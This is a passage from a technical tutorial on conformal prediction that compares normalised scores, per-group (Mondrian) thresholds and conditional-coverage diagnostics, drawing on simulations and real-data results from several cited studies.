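More data reduces the first two but not the mismatch. 90% coverage needs a threshold of 1 on the drawbridge route and 1.645 on the other, however many journeys we record.

In theory, conformalized quantile regression has an advantage here because its mismatch is zero for noise of any shape if its quantile estimates are correct, whereas scaling also requires the shape to be constant across inputs. This advantage may disappear in practice because extreme quantiles are hard to estimate. The theoretical bounds contain unknown constants, so they can't be used to determine which method is better on a given dataset.

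### A simulation with a right and a wrong σ̂

Dewolf and colleagues simulated normal noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the true average. They sorted the inputs by variance into three groups of equal size and measured coverage on 20 test sets of 1,000 examples, with a 90% target. They then repeated the test with a deliberately wrong σ̂, this time grouping the inputs by estimated variance.

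| σ̂ and grouping | Score | Low variance | Medium variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct σ̂, grouped by true variance | Plain | 95.1% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Correct σ̂, grouped by true variance | Normalised | 90.5% | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| Wrong σ̂, grouped by estimated variance | Plain | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Wrong σ̂, grouped by estimated variance | Normalised | 88.6% | 89.7% | 93.1% |

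With the correct σ̂, scaling removed almost all of the difference between the groups. Plain scores don't use σ̂, so a wrong σ̂ leaves their coverage of the truly noisy inputs at about 86%, even though it makes them appear better.

Grouping by the wrong σ̂ put the inputs of medium variance in the group with the lowest estimates and mixed the truly quiet and truly noisy inputs about equally in the other two. The average of 95.1% and 85.6% is about 90%, so each mixed group seems to have the right coverage. A check that uses σ̂ to form the groups can therefore miss the problem that a bad σ̂ causes. Dewolf and colleagues based this σ̂ on a fault they had seen in real models, which estimated the variance about correctly in noisy regions but greatly overestimated it in quiet ones.

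### Six real datasets and two checks

The same study used six public datasets of 372 to 9,568 examples each, including data on concrete strength, gas turbine output and crime rates. Dewolf and colleagues trained four kinds of model (quantile networks, quantile forests, mean-variance networks and dropout ensembles of these) and again split the inputs into three groups by estimated variance. When all inputs shared one threshold, coverage within a group was often far above or below 90%, with both plain and normalised scores. Whether it was too high or too low varied by dataset and model. Coverage stayed centred on 90% only when each group had its own threshold.

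Chance explains part of the variation. On the smallest dataset, each group had about 50 calibration examples and 25 test examples, so measured coverage would have a standard deviation of about seven percentage points between splits even for a perfect method. Nobody knows the true variance in real data, so wrong coverage in a group may come from a poor score, a poor grouping or both.

Dewolf and colleagues propose two checks that need only the calibration set. The first is to plot the cumulative distribution of the scores in each group. If the curves coincide, a single threshold gives every group the same coverage at any target. If they differ, the group whose scores tend to be larger will have too little coverage.

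The second check compares two groups' thresholds at a single target coverage. We repeatedly resample each group's calibration scores, with replacement, and compute the difference between the thresholds. If the middle 97.5% of these differences excludes zero, the groups probably need different thresholds. For several target coverages at once, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test may be more suitable because it compares whole distributions.

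Both checks have the same weakness as the simulation if σ̂ defines the groups, so they are worth repeating with groups based on ordinary features, such as age or region. If we change the score because of the results, we should recalibrate on fresh data, for the reasons in the previous section.

### A separate threshold for each difficulty group

Mondrian conformal prediction calibrates each group of inputs separately. Its name refers to the painter Piet Mondrian, who divided his canvases into rectangles. Boström and Johansson (2020), in *Mondrian conformal regressors*, combined it with difficulty estimates:

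1. Compute σ̂(x) for every calibration example.
2. Sort the examples by σ̂(x) and cut them into k groups of equal size.
3. Find a threshold from the plain absolute errors in each group.
4. Give each new input the threshold of the group that its σ̂(x) falls into.

The difficulty estimate now decides only which group an input belongs to. Within a group, every interval has the same width.

The rank argument applies to each group separately, so every group has at least 90% coverage on average, even if σ̂ is useless. Jang and Lee (2026) add in *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction Through Input Transformations* that this guarantee requires choosing the group boundaries on separate data. If we choose them on the calibration set, only the marginal guarantee is certain.

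This guarantee applies to each chosen group as a whole, so coverage can still vary among the inputs within a group. With the wrong σ̂ from the simulation, separate thresholds would change almost nothing, because coverage with plain scores was already about 90% in each group. The truly noisy inputs would still have only about 86% coverage.

Splitting the calibration set also makes coverage less stable. If we split 1,000 calibration examples into 20 groups of 50, coverage in each group has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points at a 90% target, compared with 0.9 points without the split. At a 99% target, each group needs at least 99 examples to give finite intervals, or 1,980 across 20 groups. Dewolf and colleagues would therefore prefer a normalised score when there are few examples, provided the scaled errors have similar distributions across groups.

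### Why useless estimates give the most varied widths

Boström and Johansson introduced their method because of two faults in normalised intervals. On both artificial and real data, interval widths varied widely when the difficulty estimate was poor, even though such an estimate contains little information about the error and so should give intervals of similar width. The intervals could also be several times larger than any error in the calibration set.

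*Conformal Regressors and Predictive Systems* (Boström, 2022) illustrates both faults with 10,000 calibration and 10,000 test examples. Each error is |n| × u, where n is standard normal and u is uniform between 0 and 1. The good difficulty estimate is |n| + 0.01, and the useless one replaces n with an unrelated draw from the same distribution.

At 90% target coverage, the threshold is about 0.87 for the good estimate and 2.9 for the useless one. The second is higher because some large errors are divided by tiny estimates. Both estimates vary equally between inputs, but interval widths scale with the threshold, so the useless estimate gives widths that vary more than three times as much. Its widest interval would extend about 11 units either side of the prediction, although the largest of 10,000 errors is typically little more than 3.

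Using a separate threshold for each group avoids both faults. If σ̂ is useless, the groups have similar errors and get intervals of similar width. Each threshold is also an error from the calibration set, so no finite interval can be wider than twice the largest calibration error. In Boström and Johansson's experiments, the grouped intervals were about as narrow on average as normalised ones and significantly narrower than plain ones. Their widths also varied more when the difficulty estimate was more accurate, which is desirable.

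A worked example in Boström (2022), in *crepes*, which describes a software package for these methods, is less favourable. It predicts house prices with a forest of 500 trees, at 95% target coverage. Widths are fractions of the full price range:

| Method | Coverage | Mean width | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 94.8% | 0.0589 | 0.0602 |
| Normalised by neighbours' errors | 94.9% | 0.0522 | 0.0467 |
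| Normalised by variance of trees | 94.8% | 0.0555 | 0.0546 |
| 20 groups by neighbours' errors | 95.3% | 0.0586 | 0.0436 |

The grouped intervals had the smallest median width, but their mean width was almost the same as that of the plain intervals and 12% larger than that of the normalised ones. The mean may be this large because the hardest group contains a wide range of difficulties, and every house in it gets an interval wide enough for the hardest ones. These results come from one split of one dataset. The example also doesn't include coverage by group, so we can't tell whether the extra width gave hard houses better coverage.

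One can also combine the two methods by computing normalised scores and then finding a separate threshold for each group. Widths then vary within a group and the guarantee still holds for each group, but the limit on width no longer applies. When Dewolf and colleagues tested this combination on real data, its coverage stayed close to the target in each group.

Difficulty groups can also help decide when not to predict. *Conformal Regression with Reject Option* forms them from the difficulty estimates and the share of cases the user wants to reject. Experiments with random forests on 16 datasets gave progressively tighter intervals for the remaining cases.

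### Measuring coverage where it might fail

We can't observe coverage at a single input, because each test example's true value is either inside its interval or outside. Most measures therefore calculate coverage over groups of examples. The coverage gap, for example, is the average distance between each group's coverage and the target.

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measure needs a lot of data. If each group has 100 test examples, a method with exactly 90% coverage everywhere will still show a gap of about 2.4 percentage points by chance. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) recommends hundreds of examples per group. With a fixed test set, this requires fewer, broader groups, which can hide differences in coverage within them.

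Worst-slab coverage has a similar problem, because a search through many slices of the input space will find some where coverage is low only by chance. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to find the worst slice on one part of the test data and measure its coverage on another.

Braun and colleagues replace fixed groups with a classifier that predicts, from the input alone, whether the interval will contain the true value. If coverage is 90% for every input, no classifier can do better than always predicting a 90% probability. If a classifier does better on data it wasn't trained on, that is evidence that coverage is unequal.

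In the two-group example with plain scores, coverage is 100% in the quiet group and 80% in the noisy one. Predicting a 90% chance of coverage for every input gives an average squared error of 0.09, while a classifier that has learned the two groups gets 0.08. The difference, 0.01, is the average squared distance between coverage and the target (0.1² in both groups). A weaker classifier would give a smaller difference, so a result near zero may just mean that the classifier was too weak. Apart from sampling error, the measure cannot overstate the problem.

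### How unbalanced groups mislead

In classification, researchers often group test images by the size of their label sets or by the rank the model gave the true label. Jang and Lee object that these groups can have very unequal sizes. Coverage in a group with few images depends mostly on chance, while coverage in a group with nearly all the images will be close to the target whatever the method does. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, 80% of the images fall in the first rank, and grouping by rank alone can't separate the easier images among them from the harder ones.

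They instead add a little random noise to each image and check how much the classifier's probabilities change. Images whose probabilities change more tend to be harder, and the true label ranks lower for them on average. Sorting the images by this measure and cutting them into equal groups gives two tests of adaptivity:

- T-CV is the largest distance between any group's coverage and the target.
- T-SS measures how closely average set size follows the average rank of the true label across groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight line.

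Jang and Lee also used the groups to improve the sets themselves, by giving each group its own threshold. The table shows averages over nine networks on ImageNet at 90% target coverage, using 50 groups to measure adaptivity. The scores are those from the classification section:

| Score | T-CV (percentage points) | T-SS |
|---|---|---|
| One minus probability | 30.4 | 0.54 |
| APS | 6.5 | 0.64 |
| RAPS | 15.5 | 0.62 |
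| SAPS | 14.8 | 0.67 |
| One minus probability, separate thresholds | 5.0 | 0.74 |
| SAPS, separate thresholds | 4.5 | 0.72 |

A distance of 30 points from a 90% target means the worst group had only about 60% coverage, since coverage can't exceed 100%. Using one minus the probability as the score gave the smallest sets overall but left the hardest images badly covered. Separate thresholds corrected most of this but made the sets somewhat larger. At a 95% target, the worst group was 12 points off without them and 3 points off with them.

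The two best results are close to the limit of what this test can measure. Each of the 50 groups had 400 test images, so even if true coverage were exactly 90% in every group, the worst group would typically appear almost 4 points off. The comparison also favours the new method, because Jang and Lee used the same noise test to form its groups and to evaluate it, and chose its settings to maximise T-SS.

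T-SS can't show whether hard images get enough labels, because doubling the size of every set wouldn't change it. It also falls as classifiers improve, because the true label then ranks first in almost every group, so there is little difference in difficulty to measure. With separate thresholds and one minus the probability as the score, T-SS was 0.93 for the least accurate network and 0.63 for the most accurate.

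The study includes one test of normalised regression scores, in which networks used photographs of the retina to predict how well patients see. The networks output a mean and a standard deviation. Jang and Lee compared plain scores, scores divided by the predicted standard deviation, and scaled scores with separate thresholds for each group. Separate thresholds raised T-SS but left T-CV about the same as with scaling alone. Some groups had few examples, which made their intervals too wide and their coverage too high.

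They also compared interval width with the average error. At 70% target coverage, the R² (1 is a perfect straight line) was 0.87 for scaled scores, with or without separate thresholds, and 0.89 for plain scores. But with plain scores, each calibrated model gives every patient the same interval width, so the width can't vary with the difficulty of individual patients. The 0.89 must come from something else, such as differences between the five repetitions, so the comparison is poor evidence that any of the methods adapts to difficulty.
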